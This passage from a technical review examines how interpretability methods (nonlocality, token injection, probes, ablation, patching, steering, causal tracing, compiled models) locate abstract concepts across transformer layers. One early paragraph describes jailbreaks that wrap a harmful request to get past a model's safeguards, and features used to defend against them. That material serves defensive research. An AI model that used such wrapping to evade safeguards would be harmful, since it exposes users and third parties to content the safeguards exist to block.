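If all four positions have a share of 0.25, $H$ is 2 bits. The value $2^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally influential positions that would give the same entropy. It is 1.2 in the first example and 4 in the second.

Lin and colleagues usually average $H$ over a feature's 32 strongest firings, with a window of 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name Robert has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, or about two positions, while a feature for expressions of uncertainty has 5.09 bits, or about 34 positions. A third feature in that layer, labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", has only 1.44 bits, or fewer than three positions. Sorting features by label would put the last two in the same category. But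 features that write in similar directions tend to have similar nonlocality, even when their labels have little in common.

The measure also has two limitations. It uses only a feature's strongest activations, which are a poor guide to the rest, as the neuron studies showed. It also relies on a gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes. Replacing a word could switch a feature off even where slightly changing the word's embedding has almost no effect.

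Nonlocality can still show that a feature's label is misleading when other evidence seems to support it. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, selected with a method that earlier researchers had developed to defend against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in other text to get past a model's safeguards. The method picks features that respond differently to the plain and the wrapped request, so "harmful intent" would be a natural label. But 21 of the 25 had a nonlocality of zero because they fired almost only at the first position of the plain request, where there is no earlier text to depend on.

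Amplifying those 21 features raised the rate at which the model resisted wrapped requests from 51% to 91%, while amplifying the four that responded to content barely changed it (50%). So even a feature with a large, useful effect on behaviour may detect nothing more abstract than the start of a text.

### Nonlocality by layer in Gemma-2-2B

A measure of abstractness should not depend much on which texts the researcher uses. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features from each of three layers by nonlocality, once each on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code. The rank correlations between these corpora ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 at layer 5, from 0.77 to 0.83 at layer 12, and from 0.71 to 0.73 at layer 20.

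Part of the decline with depth is measurement noise. If each feature's firings on one corpus are split into two halves, the rankings from the two halves also agree less in deeper layers. After correcting for this, the average correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.81, rather than from 0.88 to 0.72. The ranking within a layer of Gemma-2-2B is therefore reasonably stable. It is less stable in Llama-3-8B, where the corrected correlations are between 0.53 and 0.67.

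Average nonlocality in Gemma-2-2B rises until about layers 13 to 16, counted from 0 to 25, and then levels off. Models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters show the same pattern. This seems to support the common account, because features in the middle layers depend on more of the text than features in the early layers do.

However, the definition also works for the whole residual-stream vector, with $h$ in place of $z$, and the resulting curve rises in much the same way. As with the whole-layer measures, some rise is expected because attention keeps mixing in context, so almost any direction in a later layer depends on more of the text, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. The curve may therefore reflect how much the layer as a whole has mixed its inputs rather than what kind of features it has.

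Subtracting the whole stream's nonlocality from a feature's would help separate the feature's own dependence on context from what is typical of its layer. Suppose a feature in layer 5 has a nonlocality of 4 bits and the stream there has 3, while a feature in layer 20 has 4.5 bits and the stream there has 5. The layer 20 feature has the higher raw nonlocality, but the layer 5 feature depends on more context than is typical of its layer.

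The levelling off of average nonlocality also counts against the common account's claim that late layers return to handling particular tokens. If they did, nonlocality should fall in those layers. One possible reason it doesn't is that earlier features persist in the residual stream, which these dictionaries describe.

### Putting the tokens in without the meaning

Another way to test a feature is to insert the tokens that activate it most strongly into text that lacks the concept it supposedly represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning. They selected the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between texts with explicit reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into the ordinary texts, for example three single tokens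 or two pairs.

Cohen's $d$ measures the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the spread within the groups. If the average rises from 1.0 to 1.9 and the standard deviation is 1, $d$ is 0.9. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest effect across several ways of inserting the tokens. For layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with two sources of reasoning text, the result was:

| Class | Effect of injection | Mathematics problems | General questions |
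|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 2 | 1 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 36 | 35 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 or not significant | 44 | 57 |

On one dataset, 56% of the candidate features were token-driven to some degree, and on the other, 43% were. The paper's headline range of 45 to 90% comes from three larger models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Gemma-2-2B had the smallest average effects of the models tested.

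These totals make the small model's features look more token-driven than they are. With bell-shaped distributions, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a passage with injected tokens has a higher activation than an unmodified one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a feature near that threshold, the tokens are far from enough to explain when it fires. Choosing the strongest of several effects also makes features more likely to be classed as token-driven, especially in the weak class. Counting only medium and large effects gives 20% and 8%.

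An injection test can also give a large $d$ when the feature is only weakly active. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on ordinary text and 0.25 after injection, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15. Then $d$ is about 1.2, which is a large effect. But if the feature reaches 10 on real reasoning, the injected tokens produce only 2.5% of that activation. The results of an injection test should therefore include both $d$ and the activation as a share of the feature's normal peak.

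### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

A feature that passes the injection test may still depend on style or phrasing. To check this, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each context-dependent feature detected and try to construct two kinds of counterexample. The first was a text without reasoning that activated the feature. The second was a paraphrase of one of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that kept the argument but failed to activate the feature. For a feature with a peak activation of 10, a text without reasoning counted if it produced an activation above 5, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 0.5. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

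Of the 40 features tested this way in Gemma-2-2B, none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 36 as confounds with high confidence. They responded to things like procedural phrases, formal sentence structure and technical vocabulary. None of the 248 features tested in the three larger models met the criteria either.

A test that no feature passes is hard to interpret. Ten rounds of deliberate search might find three exceptions to almost any feature, including one that most people would accept as abstract. Running the same procedure on a feature already known to track meaning would show whether passing is possible. A pass rate of zero at every layer also cannot show how layers differ in abstraction.

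The failures may also come from the dictionaries. Ma and colleagues show mathematically how sparsity can favour a recurring cue over the more varied content that accompanies it. In a simplified example, reasoning adds a "therefore" direction with strength 1, plus content spread over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 each. Both parts have the same length, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. If a sparsity penalty subtracts 0.15 from every strength and sets negative results to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.85 and the other 100 directions are removed. The layer may therefore represent the reasoning even though its dictionary mostly records the cue. For this reason, Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and leave open the possibility that many features together carry the information.

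### Whether nonlocality agrees with these tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the injection test in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and compared the results with nonlocality. When they drew one context-dependent and one token-driven feature at random, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality in 73 to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer and dictionary (chance is 50%). There is no equivalent figure for Gemma-2-2B.

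The two classes differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits. Token-driven features averaged 4.03 bits at layer 10 and 4.38 at layer 19, a difference about as large as the one between classes, although the dictionaries at those layers came from different sources. Nonlocality works better for ranking features within a layer than for separating abstract features from the rest with one threshold at every layer.

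The comparison with paraphrasing needs a correction. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of 0.27 between nonlocality and paraphrase false negatives, meaning cases where a feature fails to fire on a paraphrase. Taken literally, this would mean that features with wider context fail more often, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues expected. But the detailed method shows that the 0.27 refers to robustness. For each text, it computes how much activation a rewritten version retains:

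$$R = \frac{z_{\text{rewritten}} - z_{\text{baseline}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where the baseline is the activation on an unrelated text. The score is the median retention for paraphrases minus the median retention for the same tokens in shuffled order. A feature that retains 70% under paraphrase and 40% under shuffling scores 0.3, while a detector for one word might retain 10% and 90% and score −0.8. Higher scores mean more robustness, so the positive correlation is in the expected direction and the introduction mislabels it.

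The correlation of 0.27 is probably not due to chance (96 features, $p = 0.011$), but it is still weak. Nonlocality accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the robustness ranks ($0.27^2 \approx 0.07$). The score is also biased against topic features. A feature that recognises medical text from its vocabulary may fire just as strongly when the words are in the wrong order, and would then score close to zero despite responding to the topic.

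### Translations and human ratings

Translation is a stricter test than ordinary paraphrase because it changes nearly every word. The same retention formula applies, with the translation as the rewritten text. A researcher would have to exclude names, numbers and punctuation, which often stay the same in translation and could keep a token-level feature active. The count of language-shared features in Llama-3.2-1B used only how often features fired, so it was not a test of this kind. Translation is of little use for testing GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on English.

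Human concreteness ratings provide a measure of abstractness that doesn't depend on the model. The standard collection has ratings from over 4,000 people for 40,000 English words, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Ghosh and Jiang tested four models against these ratings in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026). The models had 8 to 20 billion parameters, all larger than those considered here. They showed each model a sentence, asked how concrete one of its nouns was, and trained a small neural network to predict the human rating from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, and at 0.98 when the prompt contained only the noun.

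The correlation was high in the earliest layers. When the prompt included a sentence, the correlation peaked early and then declined. By this measure, information about abstractness is available almost from the start, whereas nonlocality rises until the middle layers.

The ratings are for nouns in isolation, though, so a probe can predict them by recognising the noun. The data contained up to 20 sentences per noun. If the same nouns appeared in both the training and test sets, the prompts without a sentence would have been identical in both, and a probe could reach a correlation of 0.98 by memorising each noun's rating. The later decline does not show that abstract information disappears either, because a model that correctly treats "window" as abstract in "window of opportunity" moves away from the rating for "window" alone.

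Ghosh and Jiang tested for this kind of shift by applying their probes to 500 pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively. The predictions for the two uses began to differ as early as layer 2. This is better evidence, because a probe that only recognised the noun could not tell the two sentences apart. But GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, and the four figurative examples printed in the paper are all about companies or employment, including one about the corporate ladder. If the other figurative sentences are similar, business vocabulary may explain part of the early difference.

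Even a perfect prediction of concreteness would capture only one sense of "abstract". *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between concreteness and imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture) across 40 words. *Where meaning lives* (2026) assembled 58 such measures for 9,966 words, including word frequency and the age at which people learn a word. Researchers can use a collection like this to check whether a supposed concreteness probe instead tracks one of the other measures.

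Researchers can also use human ratings to test single features. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated features in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B with ratings of how strongly 751 nouns relate to dimensions such as colour, emotion and social life. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The best of several thousand unrelated features would typically correlate below 0.2, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the features also fired on words outside their dimension, so a high correlation did not mean that a feature was specific to that dimension.

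### Features that pass one test and fail another

The table gives the results one would expect from these tests for four idealised features.

| The feature fires on | Nonlocality | Its top tokens in another text | Paraphrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "justice" | Low | Activate it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Any text in French | Varies | May activate it | No effect | Stops it |
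| A long passage copied from earlier in the text | High | No effect | Stops it if the copies get different wording | No effect if the copies get the same wording |
| An uncertain claim in any wording | High | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the feature for uncertain claims passes every test. The feature for "justice" fails all of them, even though the word has low concreteness. The feature for copied passages depends on a lot of text but doesn't represent what any of it means. If a 20-token passage occurs twice and all 40 positions have equal influence, the feature's nonlocality is $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits, slightly higher than the uncertainty feature's in Gemma-2-2B.

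Nonlocality is an entropy, so it measures how many positions influence a feature, but not how far apart they are. For example, a feature that fires when a single word recurs after 100 tokens may depend equally on the two occurrences and on nothing else. Its nonlocality is then 1 bit, the same as for a feature that depends equally on two adjacent words.

Such disagreements can change the shape of a depth curve. Ma and colleagues also computed token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma-3-4B, which is slightly larger than the models considered here, concentration was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones. The common account predicts this pattern, and Ma and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for reasoning features in middle-to-late layers. However, concentration also depends heavily on the choice of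 text. Among the candidate reasoning features at layer 17, it averaged 0.40 on mathematics problems and 0.64 on general questions, a larger gap than any between the three layers they compared on the same texts.

Nonlocality stays high in late layers while token concentration rises again, and a single feature can score high on both. For example, a late feature might fire on "the" when the next word is likely to be "defendant". Its nonlocality is high because it needs much of the preceding text to recognise a court case, and its token concentration is high because it fires on very few different tokens. Whether late layers count as abstract therefore depends on whether "abstract" refers to the evidence a feature uses or to the range of tokens on which it fires.

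## What happens when a layer is changed

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing a model as it runs, which cannot show whether the model uses what a layer contains. To test this, researchers change a layer's contents during a run and check whether the model's output changes. As with probes, the result depends on the method, in this case on what they change and how.

### Four kinds of intervention

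Ablation removes something. The researcher runs the model on a text, records the output, and runs it again with part of one layer's activation deleted. The later layers compute from the altered vector, and the difference between the two outputs is the effect. The deleted part can be everything a block adds, or a single direction $v$ of length 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, remove a direction with

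$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher first runs a clean text, on which the model gives the right answer, and then a corrupted version, on which it doesn't. In a third run, on the corrupted text, one activation comes from the clean run. If $m$ is the model's score for the right answer, the effect is

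$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Scores of 4 (clean), −2 (corrupted) and 2.5 (patched) give an effect of 0.75. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an effect near 1 means the patched component is sufficient to carry the information. A full sweep needs one run per component. For a 20-token text in GPT-2 small, that is 240 runs for the residual stream alone. Attribution patching approximates the effect with less compute by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output.

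An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher predicts in advance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$ and stores the sum at a location $L_1$. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at $L_1$ into a run on (1, 2, 3), and expects the output to be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An ordinary patching test would count any change from the original output of 6 as an effect, but only 12 fits the hypothesis.

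Steering adds a direction to the stream. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) collected one group of prompts whose correct next token was a chosen target, such as "9", and a second group with other answers. At each layer, the difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction. Billa added this direction to the second group's activations and measured how much the target's probability rose.

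These methods test different senses of location. In the earlier example of a 12-layer model, block 3 writes a negation direction and block 8 uses it to adjust the meaning of "good". If all of this happens at one token position, each intervention gives a different set of layers:

| Intervention | Output changes at |
|---|---|
| Delete everything one block adds | Blocks 3 and 8 |
| Delete the negation direction from the stream after a block | Blocks 3 to 7 |
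| Replace the whole stream after a block with one from a text without negation | Blocks 3 to 12 |
| Add the negation direction after a block, in a text without negation | Blocks 1 to 7 |

Deleting a block's contribution comes closest to locating where a concept is written, although it also identifies block 8. Patching the whole stream still works after block 8 because the vector then contains the adjusted meaning of "good". Steering works even after blocks 1 and 2, before the model has computed negation. This shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model uses that direction on its own.

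### Probes and interventions in the same model

Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to BERT-base, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One step towards the answer is to work out how the objects of the two sentences are related.

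Probes could read this relation at nearly every location tested, and subtracting the score on a control task did not qualitatively change this. The swaps, about a million between pairs from 1,000 examples, had the predicted effect at only a few locations. The best was in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. BERT matched the hypothesised algorithm on only some of the examples.

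This is good evidence that a probe can succeed where a representation plays no part in the answer. But some of the other locations may still be used. If the model stores the relation at two positions and reads both, replacing either copy alone may leave the answer unchanged, and swapping one location at a time would then miss both.

In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe had an accuracy above 93% at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering at early layers had no effect on the target token. In one demonstration, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network.

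The probe's accuracy may not be very informative. Billa used very unequal groups of prompts for steering. Among the prompts about sequences, 10 had the answer "November" and 423 did not. On groups like these, a classifier that always predicts "not November" is right 98% of the time. A second, nonlinear probe identified the correct geographical answer in 100% of cases at its best layer, although the model itself got only 60% right, so that probe had probably learned part of the task itself.

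The late steering effects are also weaker evidence about concepts than they seem. Logit lens accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, it correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87. Billa's explanation is that steering works when the added direction points towards the target token in the model's final conversion to probabilities. So the late layers are where steering can push a particular word into the output. This supports the common account's description of late layers, but a concept such as credibility has no single target token. Billa could steer refusal, a property of the whole response, at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

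Probing and intervention sometimes pick out the same layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* reports that probes for emotion in Llama-3.2-1B peaked around layer 10 of 16, and that knocking out layer 10's attention output noticeably reduced accuracy. But in the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the best layer for probing emotions was 27 and the best for steering them was 20, a gap of a quarter of the model's 28 layers.

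### The best detector is a poor lever

Even within one layer, a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and poor for changing it. Suppose activations have two numbers. Positive and negative texts differ by 2 on average in the first number and not at all in the second. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 2, the second a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 1. Palit and colleagues' corrected direction is then

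$$\Sigma_w^{-1}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise they share. This raises the distance between the classes from 1.4 to 2 standard deviations. But steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

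*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A layer can therefore look unimportant in a steering experiment because the researcher reused a probe's direction.

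Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Ablating 16 shared features, which ranked high both for the probe and for their estimated influence on the answer, changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating 16 random ones changed 1%. The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from ablating 54 shared features. On held-out data the gap was smaller, with 12% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

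### Whether the intervention did what it was meant to do

An ablation can have no effect either because the model doesn't use the concept or because the ablation didn't remove it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, try to distinguish these cases. They study causal probing, in which a trained probe determines how to change an activation. They then check the result with a second set of probes, trained on different data.

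Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target concept. Selectivity measures how little it changed other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) For a method that removes a concept with $k$ possible values, the checking probe should end up giving each value the same probability. If $\delta$ is the distance between that goal and what the probe actually predicts, completeness is

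$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

Suppose a method tries to erase whether a subject is singular or plural, and the checking probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.83. Then $\delta = 0.33$ and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.33 = 0.34$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of zero. Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT. These are the results for three of them in the last layer:

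| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular to plural, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the distinction, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The methods that erase the distinction were the least reliable in nearly all layers.

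A researcher who applies one linear method to every layer may see effects grow with depth only because the method works better in later layers. Using the best method for each layer creates a different problem, because the intervention then changes along with the layer. Reporting completeness and selectivity next to each effect at least lets readers see how well the intervention worked at each layer.

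This result is limited because the checks rely on probes and share their weaknesses. Canby and colleagues also measured how their interventions changed BERT's answers only for the last layer, so the ranking in earlier layers is not evidence about behaviour. Finally, grammatical number barely counts as abstract on most of the measures described earlier.

### Why the size of an effect misleads

Even a complete and perfectly selective intervention would not make layers directly comparable, because later layers may compensate for the damage. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads did most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three, other heads took over, and the model's preference for "Mary"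 over "John" fell by only about 5%. That small drop understates how much the three heads contribute when the model is intact.

A change to an early layer has more layers after it that can compensate for it or be disrupted by it. In Gemma-2-2B, a change after layer 1 passes through 24 further blocks and a change after layer 23 through only two. Cho and colleagues saw both effects when they deleted single-token features. Early deletions disrupted the following layers, while late ones changed the output directly. With one family of dictionaries, the token nearly always returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank. Because compensation and disruption work in opposite directions, there is no simple correction for depth.

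Deletion can also produce activations the model never encounters. If a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they were never trained on, rather than a signal that the concept is absent. The output may change for that reason alone. Setting the neuron to its average avoids extreme values, and patching avoids the problem for the single activation, though its combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure performs badly for a related reason, since a subject can be singular or plural but no English sentence corresponds to a subject whose number has been erased.

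The choice of intervention method can change which features appear to matter. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used attribution patching to score SAE features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The resulting ranking correlated strongly with the ranking from exact patching (0.84), but weakly with the rankings from setting features to zero (0.36) or to their mean (0.19). Methods that rank features this differently within one layer may well rank layers differently too.

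The last difficulty is that the same addition generally has a weaker effect in a later layer, because residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth and each block normalises the vector before using it. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to a residual-stream vector of length 50 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but if the residual-stream vector has a length of 200, it turns by only 1.4 degrees.

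Sadeghi and Becker scale each push to the length of the activation, which removes this difference. They then go further and compare directions at the same side effect, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. This seems the most sensible basis for comparing layers too, although an intervention that barely changes predictions on neutral text can still disrupt the task of interest.

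A suitable control for ablating a direction is to remove a random one that accounts for a similar amount of activation. Zhang and colleagues did this in Chameleon-7B, a larger model trained on images and text. In layers 0 to 7, removing a direction that separates images from text hurt spatial tasks 15.2 percentage points more than logical ones. Removing random directions that accounted for the same amount of activation produced a difference of −1.9 points.

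### Deleting and swapping whole layers

A cruder experiment removes an entire block. The model can still run because each block only adds to the stream. If block 6 is removed, the vector after block 5 goes straight into block 7. Swapping two neighbouring blocks is just as easy. If every block depended on the exact output of the one before, either change would ruin the model.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers did much less.

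Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on this and other measurements, such as counts of token-promoting neurons. The first is detokenisation. In the second, "feature engineering", the model builds features of the entities and the task. In the third, it assembles candidates for the next token, and in the fourth, it suppresses those that do not fit. The second stage is the closest equivalent to the abstract middle of the common account.

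The deletions alone are weak evidence for what that stage contains. They show that neighbouring middle blocks can compensate for one another's loss, or that each contributes little, but not what they contribute. A model that refines abstract concepts gradually over ten layers would be robust to losing one of them, and so would a model whose middle layers do very little. Next-token accuracy on ordinary text is also an insensitive measure, because many tokens are easy to predict, so deleting a layer that is essential for recognising sarcasm could hardly affect it.

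The results also make it harder to assign a concept to a single layer. If layers 6 and 7, say, can be swapped with little loss in performance, they are probably not separate steps in a fixed sequence. The most precise location one can reasonably claim is then a region of several layers.

### Causal tracing and the dispute about editing

In the best-known attempt to locate knowledge by intervention, Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for facts in GPT-2 XL using a form of patching called causal tracing (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Finally, they restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and measured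 how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Recovery was strong at the end of the prompt in late layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. It was also strong at the last token of the subject in middle layers, where feed-forward steps had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these steps recall facts about the subject. They then changed the weights of one such step so that the model gave a new answer, and took the success of these edits as support for this location. The paper is still a standard reference for this idea. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the role of feed-forward modules in factual recall.

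These experiments give only an approximate location. To get a clear signal from the feed-forward steps, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together, about a fifth of the network. Experiments on emotion inference in Llama-3.2-1B similarly needed patches that spanned three of the model's 16 layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layer with the strongest tracing effect, as they should if tracing shows where the model stores a fact. In experiments mainly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, editing that layer did not work best, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing showed little effect. For predicting whether an edit would succeed, the tracing result added almost nothing to knowing which layer was edited.

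The residual stream offers a simple explanation. If layer 20 reads facts about the subject from the stream, an edit that writes "the Space Needle is in Paris" can reach it equally well from layer 5 or layer 15. This would also explain why steering worked after blocks 1 and 2 in the example above. A successful edit at a layer is therefore not evidence that the fact is located there, though causal tracing may still measure where information matters during a run.

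Later work is divided on whether the location of an edit matters. Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), found that well-optimised edits at randomly chosen places could work about as well as edits at places picked by a localisation method. Guo, Syed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), found that location does matter under stricter tests. In models of several billion parameters, edits confined to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question was rephrased, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits placed by tracing effects on the output. Perhaps the dispute was partly about the test, because more places work for changing one answer than for changing the underlying knowledge.

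### How many features have an effect

Interventions could also improve the feature census by identifying dictionary features that make no difference to the output, so that the count can leave them out. This might exclude many features, since *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most SAE features had no causal effect in models trained on artificial languages.

Sarkar and Deka define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the number of directions in its residual stream that influence the output. For each text, a matrix $J$ records how much every output score changes when each number in the stream changes slightly. They average $J^{\top}J$ over many texts and compute

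$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar{\lambda}_i \ln \bar{\lambda}_i\Big)$$

where $\bar{\lambda}_i$ is the share of the total influence that belongs to direction $i$. If 100 directions share the influence equally, $\kappa$ is 100. Computing this exactly is too expensive, so they estimate it from SAE features. Each feature gets an attribution score, its activation multiplied by the gradient, and counts as causal if the score exceeds a threshold.

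In Gemma-2-2B, the number of causal features was 328 at each of eight layers between 1 and 23. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that this count follows from their method. They set the threshold separately for each layer so that the top 2% of features would pass, and 2% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries is 328. The count is therefore the same at every layer by construction, so it can't show how the number of causal features varies with depth. They estimated $\kappa$ itself only at layer 12, where it was about 1,990, with an interval from 545 to 5,130 that extends past the maximum possible value of 2,304.

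The threshold for counting a feature as causal fell by a factor of 20 from layer 1 to layer 23. If the layer-1 threshold were used at every layer, far fewer than 328 features would count as causal at layer 23. According to a caption in the paper, features in late layers may be over-counted, but this would happen only if the threshold were too low for those layers. Scores would be expected to fall with depth even if late features were equally important to the model, because a feature at layer 1 has 24 later blocks through which to affect the output. A lower count under a fixed threshold would therefore not show that causal features decline with depth.

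The share of causal features also depends on the size of the dictionary. At layer 12, Sarkar and Deka increased the dictionary from 16,384 to about a million entries while keeping the threshold the same. The number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number of causal features grew only 4.35-fold, so their share of the firing features fell from 2.1% to 0.6%.

Dead features distort this share further. In the dictionary for layer 11 of Pythia-410M, 58% of the 65,536 entries were dead, compared with about 3% in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary. The same threshold rule, which selects the top 2% of all entries, therefore selected 4.8% of the live entries in Pythia, more than twice the share in Gemma. Sarkar and Deka attribute the difference to the dictionary, not to Pythia. Some of the 58% may be rare rather than dead, because an entry had to fire on more than one token in 10,000 to count as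 live, and the test used only 200 prompts.

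## Models with a known answer and models with nothing to find

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right layer for a concept, so researchers can't directly check whether a probe, a feature count or an intervention has found it. They can instead test the method on a model where they know the layer, or on one with random weights, which has learned no concepts. A method that gives the wrong layer when the answer is known is unreliable. If a method finds abstract concepts in the middle layers of a random network, then finding them in the middle layers of GPT-2 is weak evidence that GPT-2 learned to represent them there.

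### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Operations that act on each position separately become feed-forward steps, and operations that move information between positions become attention steps. The compiler places each operation after everything it depends on and gives each variable separate dimensions of the residual stream.

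Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1 and then averages the marks:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two blocks. The feed-forward step of block 1 writes the mark, the attention step of block 2 writes the fraction, and the other two steps do nothing.

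A probe would find only the fraction's location. The starting embedding has a separate dimension for each token, so a probe can read the mark perfectly before block 1 has written it. The fraction depends on other positions, so no probe can recover it exactly until block 2. An intervention locates the mark better, because deleting the mark from the stream changes the model's output if it is done after block 1 but not if it is done after block 2.

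The known layers are useful only for testing methods. The compiler chooses them with a heuristic, so they are not evidence of where trained models compute things. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled models often have more layers than they need.

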